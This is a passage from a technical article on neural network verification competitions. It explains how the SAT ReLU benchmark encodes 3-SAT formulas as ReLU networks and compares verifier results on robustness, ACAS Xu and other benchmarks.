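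The theorem gives little indication of how long a particular network will take to verify. Salman and colleagues note that a mixed-integer solver is fast on networks given one type of robust training but much slower on normally trained ones. Ladner and colleagues report that widening a robust CIFAR-10 classifier raised α,β-CROWN's timeouts from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000 properties. For classifiers trained to resist larger perturbations, widening made almost no difference, with 134 and 132 timeouts.

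### A Boolean formula as a network

The SAT ReLU benchmark, designed by Edoardo Manino at the University of Manchester, illustrates the worst-case argument. It starts from 3-SAT formulas, which join clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" with "and".

Each of the v variables becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning true. Each of the c clauses becomes a hidden neuron. The one for the clause above can be

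ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause is true.

Two more neurons per variable reject values between 0 and 1. For example,

ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

is 0 when xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output, y₂, is the sum of these terms over all the variables. The network has c + 2v hidden neurons in total, and the query is y₁ ≥ 1 **and** y₂ ≤ 0. Since v is at most 100 and c is at most 5v, the networks have at most 700 hidden neurons.

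Relaxing one neuron at a time cannot show that a formula is unsatisfiable. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so y₁ is 1. The true value of y₂ is v/2, but the upper line for ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is xᵢ, so the relaxation allows y₂ to be 0. This point therefore looks like a solution of every formula. Relaxing all the hidden neurons together would be exact, because there is only one hidden layer, but computing that relaxation would amount to solving the formula.

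Splitting on ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) separates inputs below 0.5 from those above it, which amounts to choosing false or true for xᵢ. If these choices make all three terms of a clause false, y₁ can still reach 1 and y₂ can still reach 0, but not at the same input, because y₁ − y₂ is at most 0. A solution needs a difference of at least 1, so a verifier that combines the two rows can discard the case immediately, much as a SAT solver backtracks when a clause fails.

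The table shows how many of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas each tool proved and how many of the 50 satisfiable ones it solved. The 2025 results come from Kaulen and colleagues and the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. Bright and ACT are verifiers from the University of Kent and the University of New South Wales.

| Tool | 2025: proved / solved | 2026: proved / solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
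| NeuralSAT | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| CORA | 50 / 50 | 50 / 49, 1 incorrect |
| vibecheck | not entered | 50 / 50 |
| Bright | not entered | 50 / 50 |
| PyRAT | 9 / 50 | 39 / 50 |
| nnenum | 9 / 35 | 3 / 28 |
| NNV | 2 / 16 | 0 / 50 |
| ACT | not entered | 1 / 50 |
| n2v | not entered | 0 / 50 |
| SobolBox | 0 / 10, 33 incorrect | 0 / 49 |
| SuperSimple | not entered | 31 / 34, 14 incorrect |
| Agate | not entered | 1 / 0, 42 incorrect |

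In 2026, ACT, NNV and n2v found solutions to all 50 satisfiable formulas but produced only one proof between them. Agate's incorrect results came at least partly from a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

SuperSimple's 31 proofs are suspicious because it never branches, and a relaxation of single neurons shouldn't be able to prove any of these formulas. Rounding is a likely explanation. The relaxed lower bound on y₂ is exactly 0, so a tiny numerical error could make it positive and produce a false proof. That would also explain the 14 incorrect results.

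The best tools solved every formula, so these instances aren't hard, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Modern SAT solvers handle random formulas with 100 variables very quickly. The benchmark mainly tests whether verifiers are correct, since its answers are known in advance.

### Plain robustness and rewritten networks

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had higher success rates on benchmarks that put part of the specification or its surroundings into the network than on ordinary robustness benchmarks. This suggests that building a specification into the network does not make proofs much harder for that tool. The table gives the share of instances that three tools settled, either with a proof or with a counterexample. The first five benchmarks are the ordinary robustness ones.

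| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 64.5% | 56.0% | 43.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9,408 | 87.5% | 76.5% | 51.5% |
| Vision transformers | 3,072 | 62.5% | 33.5% | 41.5% |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 85.0% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 5,376 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| cGAN | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Distribution shifts | 792 | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
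| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 100% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| NN4Sys | 1–308 | 100% | 61.9% | 20.6% |
| ml4acopf | 22–402 | 91.3% | no result | 56.5% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 100% | no result | no result |

cGAN joins two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from that image. The estimate must stay close to the request.

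These figures don't show that rewriting makes verification easier. The rewritten benchmarks mostly have far fewer inputs, which makes it practical to split the input box. The 792 inputs of the distribution-shift benchmark presumably include 784 pixels of a fixed image, so only a few vary. The networks also differ in size and architecture.

Time limits also differ. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks allow 100 seconds per instance, while LinearizeNN had an average limit of 15 minutes in 2026. The CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer benchmarks also exclude instances that basic bound propagation could easily prove, which lowers the success rates. The α,β-CROWN team designed NN4Sys and LSNC-ReLU, so these benchmarks may suit its tool better than other tools.

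Success rates can also change quickly. PyRAT's rate on NN4Sys rose from 20.6% in 2025 to 84.0% in 2026. Only α,β-CROWN could handle LSNC-ReLU in 2025, but a year later vibecheck could handle all of it.

A high share of settled instances doesn't always mean many real proofs. In 2025, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties hold, partly because one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees. α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so at most 171 can hold. NNV still got full marks under the strict rule for checking counterexamples, but received 19 penalties when the rule allowed a tolerance of one millionth.

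ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties in 2026, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them. The benchmark excludes most instances with counterexamples, so it would probably not expose false proofs.

### Closer to a controlled test

ACAS Xu allows a better comparison because the competition checks several properties on the same networks with the same time limit. In 2026, SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true instances, but none of the first 45 instances, which are all true and presumably test property 1. That property limits the score for "clear of conflict" on each network. Its specification is a single output row, so Boolean structure can't be the obstacle. All 54 proofs came from the other instances, most of which have an "or" in the safe condition.

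The most likely reason is the input region. Property 1 doesn't restrict the angle to the intruder or its heading, while property 3 restricts both tightly. With branching, α,β-CROWN typically needed only about two seconds per instance of property 1.

Other 2026 results also show how much the number of proved properties depends on branching. On a malware-classification benchmark, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN proved 120 and 121 properties, respectively. They proved 26 and 194 on NN4Sys, 14 and 59 on LinearizeNN, and 0 and 6 on cersyve. Branching doesn't account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

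Results on the version of ACAS Xu with isomorphic networks suggest that comparing networks is harder than checking one. PyRAT, vibecheck and CORA each settled at most 80% of the instances in this version, but at least 98.9% of those in the ordinary one. α,β-CROWN settled every instance in both. The two benchmarks have similar time limits, but they differ in the number of networks and possibly in the input regions.

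In the cleanest test so far, by Alberti and colleagues, PyRAT proved fewer ACAS Xu properties when the unit conversion was inside the network. The test varied only how the user stated the property, but it covered one network per property and measured only CAISAR's translation.

### SMT-based tools on the same instances

Marabou came second of seven tools in the 2023 competition (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*) and third of eight in 2024. Both times it ran without a GPU, on hardware that cost the same as α,β-CROWN's GPU machine. By then it also used abstract interpretation and a specialised optimisation procedure, so these placings don't show how the original Reluplex method would have done. Its answers on the vision transformers turned out to be unreliable, because the optimiser it relied on could wrongly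 report that no counterexample existed.

Marabou didn't enter in 2025 or 2026. NeuralSAT came second and fourth in those years. If its SMT-style architecture gave it an advantage on properties with more Boolean structure, the SAT ReLU and YOLO benchmarks would be good places to look for it. Both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN solved all of SAT ReLU. On YOLO, where at least one bounding box must still detect the object, in 2025 NeuralSAT settled 72.2% of the instances and α,β-CROWN settled 84.7%. In 2026 the figures were 88.9% and 91.7%.

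No general-purpose SMT solver entered any of these four competitions as a verifier, so the results can't show how Z3 or Yices would do on today's benchmarks, although both already struggled with the 300 ReLUs of ACAS Xu in 2017.
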